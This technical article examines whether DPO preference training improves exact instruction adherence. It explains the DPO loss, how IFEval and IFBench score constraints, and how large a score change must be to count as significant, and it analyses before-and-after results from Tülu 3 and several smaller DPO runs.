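# Does DPO-style preference optimisation improve exact instruction adherence?

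## What DPO trains and how exact adherence is measured

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person, another model or a program has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the main way of training models on human judgements. Developers of open models began using it within months, usually to make chat answers more helpful.

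Many requests to a language model also carry literal conditions, such as a limit of 200 words, valid JSON, or a particular keyword. A constraint is a requirement on the form or content of an answer, and an answer shows exact adherence when it satisfies every constraint in the prompt. It is not obvious that DPO should improve exact adherence. In some published training runs, scores on the usual benchmark rose by several points after DPO, while in others they barely moved or fell. Interpreting these results requires knowing what DPO rewards, what the benchmarks count, and how large a change must be to be meaningful.

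### One prompt and two answers

Take the prompt "Describe Lisbon in exactly three bullet points, without commas." One answer consists of the bullets "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal", "It stands on hills above the Tagus" and "Old trams climb its steep streets". It is dull but follows both instructions. Another answer also has three bullets, but each runs to several lines and contains commas. They describe the tiled façades, viewpoints, fado houses and custard tarts. Anyone planning a trip would rather read the second answer, even though it breaks the instruction to avoid commas.

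A short program called a verifier can determine which answer complies by counting the bullet markers and searching for commas. Developers can't measure helpfulness with a short program, so they ask people or, more cheaply, a second language model (an LLM judge) which answer is more helpful.

Exact adherence and general helpfulness can move in opposite directions in real models too. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) compared one model before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable constraints. They asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well each version's answers served the prompt with the constraint deleted. The judge rated the earlier version higher, although it met fewer constraints. This shows that answers can get worse in other respects while compliance improves. Because the judge never saw the constraints, it doesn't show whether a judge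 given the whole prompt would have noticed the breaches. In an extreme example from the paper, the prompt posed a profit calculation for a flower shop and demanded at least 972 words, several fixed keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained model produced little except the keywords, repeated over and over in bold.

### The DPO loss

Over a dataset of preference pairs, the quantity that DPO minimises is

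$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

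The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is the logarithm of the model's probability of giving answer $y$ divided by the starting model's probability of giving it. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The margin $m$ is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, so the loss on a single pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. At the first step the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 10 lowers the loss to 0.31, and a margin of −10 raises it to 1.31.

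The formula comes out of the RLHF objective. In RLHF a developer fits a reward model $r(x,y)$ to preference data and then looks for the language model that maximises expected reward minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie). On paper this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

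$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by solving the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. They then put this into the Bradley-Terry model of preference, where the probability that one answer beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, leaving the expression inside the DPO loss. Minimising the loss therefore fits a reward that would explain the labels, without a separate reward model, but the derivation doesn't specify what that reward measures.

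The gradient makes this concrete. On one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

so a training step pushes towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, points out that a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference while a small one lets it drift, and that only the margin counts, so the loss can go down even while the chosen answer itself becomes less likely.

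An LLM judge asked to choose the better of the two Lisbon descriptions will probably pick the richer one, which is full of commas. That answer becomes $y_w$, and the update makes it more likely even though the prompt forbids commas. A verifier picks the plain answer instead, which swaps the labels. At the start of training, the weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is one half under either labelling, so the swap exactly reverses the update. The label is DPO's only information about which answer obeys the constraint.

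Most real preference data presumably lies between these extremes, since a judge that reads the whole prompt will catch some breaches and forgive others. The label also applies to the answer as a whole. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over all its tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), so an update towards the plain Lisbon answer favours its short sentences and flat tone as well as its lack of commas. Across thousands of pairs, differences unrelated to the label should roughly cancel, but differences correlated with it will not. If the compliant answers in a dataset are mostly the shorter ones, a model can learn to be brief and only incidentally learn to comply. This follows from the form of the loss rather than from an experiment, but it is the reason to check how the chosen and rejected answers differed in any training run.

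### Where DPO sits in training

DPO usually comes in the middle of a sequence. After pre-training, developers apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to respond to requests in a sensible format by imitating example answers. DPO then starts from the SFT model, which also serves as the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues sample both answers in each pair from that SFT model, which makes the pairs on-policy, whereas a developer who reuses a public dataset with answers from other models is training on off-policy pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) typically comes last. The model generates answers during training and receives a reward for each one that passes a verifier's check. A common algorithm for this is GRPO, which scores each sampled answer against the others in its group. This order is a convention, and Pyatkin and colleagues also ran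 GRPO directly on SFT models and on pre-trained models that had been through neither SFT nor DPO. The effect of DPO is best measured by comparing the model after DPO with the checkpoint from which DPO started, because a finished model's score reflects every stage of training.

### How IFEval counts

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test of exact adherence. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, each with its own verifier. These cover keywords, response language, length, letter case, punctuation, opening and closing phrases, and formats such as JSON or a title in double angular brackets. "Exactly N bullet points" and "no commas" are both included, so the Lisbon prompt could be an IFEval item.

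Zhou and colleagues began by attaching one to three randomly selected constraints to each base prompt. They then used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and used one again to rephrase the prompts so that models weren't tested on a single phrasing of each rule. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports 834 constraints in the finished set, which is about one and a half per prompt.

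The verifiers check only the constraints. One of the paper's example prompts is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words. Three short lines with a name, a place and a year pass, and would pass even if the name were wrong. The example also shows that a model would satisfy some constraints without being given them. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, separates out the rules that go against models' default behaviour, and all twelve model builds it tested did worse on those rules than their overall scores suggest. IFEval does not separate out such constraints. Training that only lengthens a model's answers could therefore raise its score on "at least 400 words" and lower it on "at most 50 words" without changing how well the model follows instructions in general.

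Every set of answers yields four scores. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint, and it is the closest match to exact adherence. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met, so an answer that meets one of two constraints gets partial credit. The gap between them is large. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* reports that one fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met every constraint on 380 of 541 prompts (70.2%), while the same answers met 647 of 834 individual constraints (77.6%).

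Both can be scored strictly or loosely. Strict scoring runs the verifier on the answer as the model wrote it. Loose scoring runs it on eight versions of the answer, and the constraint counts as met if any version passes. The eight are the original and the results of applying three edits, alone or in combination: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, removing the first line, and removing the last line. Zhou and colleagues introduced loose scoring because a simple string match can fail an answer unfairly. For example, if a prompt demands the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model bolds it, the asterisks break the match. They also conceded that loose scoring passes some answers that do violate the constraint, so they treat it as a complement to strict scoring.

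A small invented test shows how far the four numbers can diverge. It has four prompts and six constraints.

| Answer | Constraints | Met (strict) | Met (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain Lisbon answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The richer Lisbon answer, with commas | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Valid JSON under an opening line "Sure, here is the answer:", where the prompt wanted only JSON | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 58 words, ten of them in the first line, where the limit was 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

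Only the plain Lisbon answer passes in full under strict scoring, so prompt-level strict accuracy is 1 in 4, or 25%. Instruction-level strict accuracy is 3 in 6, or 50%. Loose scoring deletes the first line of the JSON answer and of the 58-word answer, and both then pass, which raises prompt-level accuracy to 75% and instruction-level accuracy to 83%. Passing the JSON answer is debatable, because a person would not mind the greeting but software would fail to parse the output. The 58-word answer is clearly over the limit, yet loose scoring passes it.

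It is not always clear which of the four metrics a published figure uses. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) uses prompt-level strict accuracy in its main results. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, which would give 58% in the invented test. GPT-4's original 2023 results range from 76.9% (prompt-level strict) to 85.4% (instruction-level loose), a difference of more than eight points for the same model. IFEval scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparison, and a before-and-after pair from one paper is much better.

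### IFBench and the current scores

Pyatkin and colleagues observed that by mid-2025 many leading models, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval. They suspected that developers had trained towards its 25 constraint types. This suspicion had some basis, since NVIDIA's report on its Nemotron-4 340B model describes generating training data from IFEval's own list. So they built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types that do not occur in IFEval. The requests come from real chatbot conversations that were left out of the dataset's public release, and human annotators checked that each constraint made sense for its request. The constraints include using at least a given number of different conjunctions, keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences, and writing every Nth word in French. Models that did well on IFEval, including GPT-4.1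 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

The IFBench paper attributes that drop to overfitting, meaning that models had learned the 25 familiar constraints without learning to obey constraints in general. This is probably part of the explanation, since varying how many of IFEval's constraint types went into training clearly affected the IFEval score but affected the IFBench score much less. But IFBench was also designed to include difficult constraints, and keeping a fixed ratio of sentence types is harder than avoiding commas, so the raw gap between the two benchmarks reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. IFBench can still help in judging a training method, because a gain on IFEval without a matching gain on IFBench may be specific to the familiar types.

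Scores on IFBench have since risen a great deal. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, which reports the company's own independent measurements, ranked Grok 4.3 (Medium) first at 83.3%, ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. The ranking does not follow general capability. In May 2026 Ai2, which developed IFBench, published Artificial Analysis scores of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 75.9% for GPT-5.5, and between 54.3% and 58.6% for the leading Claude models. These included Claude Opus 4.7, which tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the company's general index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggested to Ai2 that laboratories focus on coding and tool use, and that precise instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. The company's scores may not be exactly comparable with those in research papers, since according to labindex.pages.dev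 it runs 294 of the 300 prompts.

IFEval has no comparable independent source. The aggregator LLM Stats lists 64 results, all reported by the models' own developers and none verified. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B has the highest score, 95.0%. If that figure is prompt-level, the model fails fewer than 30 of the 541 prompts. Most of the training runs relevant to DPO involve smaller or older models that score between 60% and 85%, so IFEval can still show a gain or a loss.

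### How large a change has to be

A score on 541 prompts is an estimate, and another 541 prompts of the same kind would have given a slightly different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a benchmark as a random draw from a large unseen population and applies ordinary sampling statistics. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of the score is

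$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 81% on IFEval, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.19 / 541}$, or about 1.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from roughly 77.7% to 84.3%.

If two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$, which is larger than the standard error of either score. Near 65%, each score has a standard error of about 2.05 points, and their difference has one of about 2.9. A model's score would then have to change by 5.7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and many of the changes that papers attribute to DPO are smaller.

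The independent formula is too pessimistic, though, when both models have answered the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for everyone, and that shared difficulty drops out if one compares the models prompt by prompt. Suppose that a model passes 17 fewer prompts after DPO, a fall of 3.1 points, and that this net figure consists of 40 prompts lost and 23 gained. The other 478 prompts came out the same both times and contribute almost nothing to the uncertainty. With $b$ prompts lost and $c$ gained, Miller's paired formula reduces to

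$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which here gives $\sqrt{63 - 0.5}\,/\,541$, or about 1.5 points. The fall is 2.15 standard errors and just clears the threshold. Under the independent formula, at scores near 65%, the same fall would be barely more than one standard error and would look like nothing. The number of prompts that change hands matters as much as the net result. If the 17 had come from 120 lost and 103 gained, the paired standard error would be 2.8 points and the advantage of pairing would be nearly gone.

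Papers seldom report how many prompts were lost and gained, so readers have to guess the paired error for most published runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares a very large number of model pairs on many benchmarks and finds that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of a single score. For IFEval, that is about 2.1 points for scores near 65% and 1.7 points near 81%, so the thresholds for telling a change from noise are about 4 and 3.3 points. Wang expects smaller errors in controlled comparisons of closely related models, and a model before and after DPO is such a pair. Under all of these calculations, a two-point change on one IFEval run is hard to tell from noise, while an eight-point change is well above it.

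Scores also vary between repeated runs of one model. Language models normally choose each token with some randomness, so the same model can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, two evaluations of a single model can differ by more than the published scores of two separate models. Wang calls this component prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which arises from the choice of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. The formulas above, applied to one answer per prompt, already include both, but the spread across five repeated runs includes only prediction noise, because all five use the same prompts. A reported result of "plus or minus 0.5 over five runs" therefore shows that the measurement is repeatable on those prompts, but not that the result would hold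 on others. A model that answers with no randomness would have a run-to-run spread of zero and still be subject to the full data noise.

Repeated runs are also useful because averaging them reduces the prediction part of the error, which Wang found is typically the larger part in paired comparisons. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, two answers per question cut the total variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

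The formulas take the two checkpoints as given, so they do not account for the somewhat different model that a second DPO run with another random seed would have produced. For instruction-level scores, treating the 834 constraints as independent trials understates the error, because constraints in the same prompt share a single answer and tend to pass or fail together. Miller recommends clustering the standard errors by prompt instead. The error bars also apply only to more prompts with IFEval's 25 constraint types, so even a very precise IFEval score does not guarantee similar performance on other types. IFBench tests other types, but less precisely. It has 300 prompts, so its standard errors are about a third larger than IFEval's at the same score, and a single prompt changes the score by a third of a percentage point.

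## Tülu 3, where IFEval rose eight points after DPO

One of the clearest gains in exact adherence after DPO comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models that Ai2 published in November 2024. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, at sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They released the checkpoint from every stage, so anyone can compare the models just before and after DPO. An IFEval score of 81% was high for an 8-billion-parameter model in 2024 (Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 80.6%), but developers now report scores up to 95%. The comparison between stages is still informative because it doesn't depend on how the model ranks today.

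The 8B model scored as follows. Pyatkin and colleagues supplied the IFBench figures when they tested the same checkpoints in 2025.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| IFBench | 20.7 | 25.5 | 28.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures chat quality as the percentage of prompts on which an LLM judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems.

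The IFEval gain of 8.3 points is 45 of the 541 prompts. The two scores have standard errors of 1.9 and 1.7 points, which gives their difference a standard error of 2.5 if they are treated as independent. The gain is therefore about 3.3 standard errors, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. A paired comparison would probably put it above four. The RLVR stage added another 1.3 points, or seven prompts, which is too few to interpret. The 405B model gained 1.0 point during RLVR even though its data for that stage contained only maths problems.

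These are prompt-level loose scores, as the evaluation settings specify, although one table in the paper labels the same numbers "strict". The models always generated the most likely next token, so the scores don't vary randomly between runs.

Selection may have slightly inflated the gain. Lambert and colleagues kept the preference data mix that did best on twelve benchmarks, including IFEval. But they went mainly by the average of all twelve, which limits how much a lucky IFEval score could have affected the choice, and such luck is unlikely to account for much of an eight-point rise.

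It is harder to tell what caused the IFEval gain. Chat quality and maths also improved, with the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rising from 31.5 to 42.0. The gain could therefore be part of a broad improvement in the model's answers, although the score on the HumanEval coding test fell from 86.2 to 83.9 and the safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2. It could also come from the part of the preference data that dealt with constraints.

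### Where the pairs came from

The 8B model trained on 271,409 preference pairs.

| Source of the prompts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts already used in SFT | 116,355 | 43% |
| Ordinary instructions with an IFEval-type constraint attached ("IF-augmented") | 65,530 | 24% |
| UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset | 41,635 | 15% |
| Synthetic prompts with IFEval-type constraints ("Persona IF") | 19,890 | 7% |
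| WildChat, real conversations with chatbots, reused from SFT | 17,207 | 6% |
| WildChat prompts in which the user had set a constraint | 10,792 | 4% |

Most pairs came from one pipeline. For each prompt, four models each wrote an answer, drawn at random from a pool of open and proprietary models of different sizes and families. For some prompts, the Tülu SFT model wrote one of the answers. Lambert and colleagues call the resulting pairs on-policy, although the other answer in each pair came from a different model. They list 19,444 such pairs, or 7% of the mix. In their tests, including the SFT model's answers gave a better average score than using only other models' answers.

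GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean across the four ratings became the chosen one, and the rejected one was a random pick from those with a lower mean.

The judge scored instruction following, but that score counted for only a quarter of the total. Suppose GPT-4o gives the richer description of Lisbon 3 for instruction following because it contains commas, and 5 for everything else. Its mean is 4.5. The plain answer gets 5 for instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but only 2 for helpfulness, so its mean is 4.25. The answer that broke the rule becomes the chosen one, even though it lost points for the commas.

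Other judge prompts don't separate the aspects. Under the one in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the judge chooses which of two assistants "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better". It gives a single verdict based on factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and has to decide for itself how much a broken word limit matters.

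Changing the judge made little difference to IFEval scores in Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, then trained a model on each set of labels. The trained models scored between 58.2 and 60.4 on IFEval, a spread of about one standard error. All five judges may have failed to penalise the same instruction violations, so the similar scores don't show that the judges were good at catching them.

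The training also used a variant of the loss. Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, $|y|$, so the margin becomes

$$m_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\rho(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\rho(y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

Ordinary DPO sums the log-ratio over tokens, so a longer answer can build up a larger total. Tülu 3 divides this sum by the answer's length, which is meant to counter judges' usual bias towards longer answers. Per-token values are much smaller than sums, so $\beta$ was 5 here rather than something like 0.1.

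In early trials on UltraFeedback, the SFT model averaged 55.7 across the benchmarks, ordinary DPO 55.2, and the best length-normalised run 57.3. This is weaker evidence for length normalisation than the scores suggest, because ordinary DPO made three passes over the data and the best run made one. With three passes and otherwise identical settings, the length-normalised version averaged 53.4, so the training settings mattered at least as much as the formula.

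### Pairs built around a constraint

Lambert and colleagues made the Persona IF pairs differently, without having GPT-4o rate the answers. They started with synthetic prompts that had verifiable constraints and already had answers in the SFT data. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, so that an answer to the new prompt would no longer satisfy the old one. The original answer became the chosen one, and an answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected one.

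For the Lisbon prompt, the rewrite might drop the ban on commas, and the rejected answer would then be a competent three-bullet description that contains commas. The two answers should be about equally helpful, so the label mostly reflects whether an answer follows the constraint. The SFT model had already trained on the chosen answers, so most of the new information in these pairs is in the rejected ones.

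Lambert and colleagues report that adding the Persona IF pairs significantly raised IFEval scores. Similar persona-based preference sets for maths and coding did not improve the skills they targeted, so aiming the prompts at a skill was evidently not enough to improve it.

Persona IF did little harm to other scores. It raised the average over the whole suite when added to the pairs from reused SFT prompts, and lowered it slightly when added to a fuller mix. That average could hide a loss in chat quality, because AlpacaEval is only one of its twelve scores and a 3.6-point drop there alone would lower the average by only 0.3. But the final mix included Persona IF and the model still gained 21 points on AlpacaEval, so any harm to chat must have been small compared with the benefit of the other pairs.

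The IF-augmented pairs went through the ordinary pipeline, in which GPT-4o's ratings decided the labels. Lambert and colleagues generated about 66,000 more pairs of this type and ran verifiers on the chosen answers, but only about 26,000 passed. In roughly six out of ten pairs, the answer that GPT-4o rated highest had broken at least one constraint.

The judge is only part of the cause. Randomly attached constraints will sometimes be a poor fit for their prompts, and if all four answers fail, the judge can only pick the best of them, and DPO still uses the resulting label.

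The 26,000 verified pairs raised IFEval by one point, which is within the noise and much less than one would expect. A likely reason is that the verifiers checked only the chosen answers. If the rejected answer also met the constraint, the two answers differ only in other qualities, and the pair carries no information about compliance. Persona IF is designed so that the rejected answer breaks a constraint that the chosen one was written to satisfy. The two datasets differ in other ways, including their prompts and the source of their answers, so comparing them is not a controlled test of this explanation. The explanation does fit the DPO loss, which responds only to differences within a pair.

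Using Persona IF and the verified pairs together gave the best IFEval score but lowered the average slightly further. For the final 8B mix, Lambert and colleagues preferred Persona IF with the unverified IF-augmented pairs. If the same failure rate held there, about 40,000 of the chosen answers in the final training data broke a constraint, and IFEval rose eight points despite them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

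Both synthetic datasets took their constraints from IFEval. For Persona IF, Lambert and colleagues wrote 33 sample instructions, one or two for each of IFEval's 25 constraint types, and had GPT-4o produce nearly 30,000 new prompts from these samples and a large collection of invented personas. They used the same list of constraints for IF-augmented. Together the two datasets supplied 85,420 pairs, or 31% of the 8B mix. The team screened its training data for copies of test prompts, which guards against memorised questions but doesn't prevent a model from being trained on the exact types of constraint that IFEval tests.

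An ablation from the SFT stage gives an idea of how narrow the benefit of such practice can be. To check for overfitting, Lambert and colleagues built a test called IFEval-OOD (for "out of distribution"), with 52 constraints that are not in IFEval, and did not look at its results while developing the models. They then trained an SFT model without any of the persona data. Its IFEval score was 53.6, against 72.8 with the data. On IFEval-OOD it scored 18.0, against 17.6. The persona data had added 19 points on familiar constraints and nothing on unfamiliar ones. (The ablation also removed persona prompts for maths and coding, but those are unlikely to explain a drop of this size in IFEval.)

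The DPO stage looks better by this measure. The 8B model's score rose from 17.6 to 23.9 on IFEval-OOD and from 20.7 to 25.5 on IFBench. Some of what the model learned from the preference pairs apparently carried over to constraints it was not trained on.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the IFEval gain. The rise on IFBench is about 14 prompts, or 1.4 standard errors if the scores are independent. If the paired error is close to the error of a single score, which Wang found to be typical, the rise is about two standard errors, right at the threshold. The IFEval-OOD score also rises, but this is not separate confirmation, because the test shares constraints with IFBench, such as mentioning a given number of people's names, and both tests compare the same two checkpoints.

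A one-point gain also removes a larger share of the failures on IFEval than on IFBench. After SFT the model failed 27.2% of IFEval prompts, and after DPO it failed 18.9%, so DPO removed almost a third of the failures. On IFBench the failure rate fell from 79.3% to 74.5%, which is only 6% of the failures. Part of that difference arises because IFBench is harder.

Pyatkin and colleagues break down the 8B model's scores after DPO by constraint type. The model met 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints but only 35.2% of IFBench's. Within IFEval, it did worst on length, at 68.6%. In IFBench, it met 13.3% of the sentence constraints and 7.0% of the word constraints. Even after its largest gain, the model reliably met only a few familiar kinds of constraint and failed most new ones.

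The improvement that carried over may have come from the preference pairs unrelated to IFEval's list of constraints. The 10,792 WildChat prompts contained constraints that real users had set, and GPT-4o rated instruction following on every prompt in the pipeline, including those without explicit constraints. Ablating the preference datasets and scoring the resulting models on IFBench could settle this.

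### The larger models

The IFEval gain mostly doesn't appear again in the 70B and 405B models, though it should if DPO on this kind of data generally improved exact adherence.

| Model | IFEval, SFT to DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SFT to DPO | GSM8K, SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 72.8 to 81.1 | 12.4 to 33.5 | 76.2 to 84.3 |
| 70B | 82.1 to 82.6 | 26.3 to 49.6 | 91.1 to 93.5 |
| 405B | 82.4 to 85.0 | 30.4 to 49.8 | 93.6 to 94.2 |

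At 70B, the IFEval gain is half a point, or about three prompts, and the same model's IFEval-OOD score fell from 26.8 to 26.4. At 405B, the IFEval gain is 2.6 points, about 1.2 standard errors if the scores are independent, and it probably wouldn't be statistically significant in a paired comparison either. Both results are consistent with a small true improvement but aren't good evidence for one.

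Chat quality, however, rose by 19 to 23 points at every size. A preference mix can evidently make answers much more attractive to a judge while leaving exact adherence nearly unchanged. This counts against the idea that the 8B model's IFEval gain was just a by-product of generally better answers.

Several things could explain the difference between the model sizes. Lambert and colleagues left Persona IF out of the 70B mix and added 82,783 other WildChat pairs, which cut the share of pairs with IFEval-type constraints from 31% to 20%. They also trained the larger models at a lower learning rate. And the 70B model scored 82.1 before DPO, higher than the 8B model scored after it. The 70B model still had room to improve, since Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, from the same base model, scored 88.0. But the prompts that a model scoring 82% still fails are presumably harder than those that a model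 scoring 73% fails.

Lambert and colleagues suggest another reason in a different context. The original UltraFeedback data replaced their own mix less well at 70B than at 8B, and they suspect this is because weaker models wrote most of its answers. The same could apply to parts of the Tülu pool.

The missing Persona IF pairs look like the most important factor at 70B, because they were what moved IFEval in the 8B ablations. A 70B run with those pairs restored would test this.

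Scores for finished models from other recipes can't replace such a test, because they combine the effects of every training stage. Pyatkin and colleagues measured Ai2's OLMo 2 instruct model, released in November 2024, at 61.7 on IFEval and 16.7 on IFBench. Both scores are lower than Tülu 3 8B's after SFT alone, but OLMo 2 could have reached them whether DPO helped or hurt. Ai2's later Olmo 3 Think does have scores from before and after DPO, and its adherence fell.

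## General chat preferences, with small IFEval changes and longer answers

Few public preference datasets contain as many explicit constraints as the Tülu 3 mix. Most record which of two chat answers a person or an LLM judge rated better overall. Some prompts include a word limit or a required format, but the label also depends on everything else in the answers. After DPO training on this kind of data, four small models each passed between 4 and 12 more of IFEval's 541 prompts than before, compared with a gain of 45 for Tülu 3 8B.

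### One chat model and four random seeds

The most careful of these comparisons is in *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, July 2026). The team trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open chat model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated several models' answers to a wide range of prompts. The DPO runs made one pass over 10,000 pairs of answers. All runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (here 2.2% of the model's size) and leaves the original weights unchanged. The team repeated each run with four random seeds to show how much the score varies by chance.

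They also tried three other preference methods. KTO uses answers individually labelled as desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. It makes desirable answers more likely, and undesirable ones less likely, than they were under the reference model. ORPO has no reference model and adds a term to the ordinary SFT loss that raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. SimPO also has no reference model and scores each answer by its average log-probability per token.

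| Training | IFEval, prompt-level | IFEval, instruction-level | Mean answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 65.2 | 247 |
| SFT on chosen answers | 52.3 ± 0.6 | 63.5 ± 0.7 | 312 |
| DPO | 54.9 ± 0.7 | 66.5 ± 0.6 | 271 |
| KTO | 54.0 ± 0.5 | 66.0 ± 0.5 | 278 |
| ORPO | 54.3 ± 0.6 | 65.8 ± 0.6 | 255 |
| SimPO | 54.0 ± 0.8 | 65.6 ± 0.7 | 285 |

The lengths come from 805 general chat instructions rather than from IFEval.

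DPO added 2.2 points, or about 12 prompts. The ± figures are standard deviations over the four seeds, so seed variation gives the DPO mean a standard error of only 0.35 points, and a lucky training run can't explain the gain. But all four models answered the same 541 prompts. A single score near 53% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the paired error is roughly the same, the result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about six points on other prompts of the same kind. The four preference methods differ by at most 0.9 points, or five prompts, which is too little to rank them.

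Imitating the chosen answers did not improve prompt-level adherence and lowered instruction-level adherence by 1.7 points. The small gain from DPO therefore seems to depend on the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers.

Yao and colleagues got a larger gain from their method, DMAPO, which changes the data but still trains with KTO. The Mistral model wrote four answers to each prompt. Three copies of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, rated them for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and a fourth copy took off points for errors. Only answers with three high scores or three low ones stayed in the dataset, which left 1,871 of 54,236. KTO on this set reached 57.3 ± 0.5 on IFEval, about 25 prompts above the starting model, even though no evaluator was specifically assigned to check constraints. A random sample of the same size from the same pool gave 52.8, so using the model's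 own answers was not enough. The team also trained DPO on pairs from the filtered answers, but compared those models on chat scores, not on IFEval.

A second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, barely improved, scoring 58.5 before training and 59.2 after either DPO or DMAPO, a gain of four prompts. The starting score is suspicious because Lambert and colleagues measured the same model at 80.6. Their figure uses loose scoring, but that normally adds only a few points. Something in the evaluation probably lowered the model's score. If so, this run is weak evidence of how DPO affects a model that already follows constraints well.

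### A low baseline and a small Qwen model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) report an even lower baseline in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using pairs labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. Strict accuracy on IFEval rose from 32.35% to 34.01%, and loose accuracy from 39.56% to 40.67%. Their appendix doesn't specify the scoring level, but the strict scores must be prompt-level because they match 175 and 184 of the 541 prompts exactly and match no whole number of the 834 individual constraints. The strict gain is therefore nine prompts.

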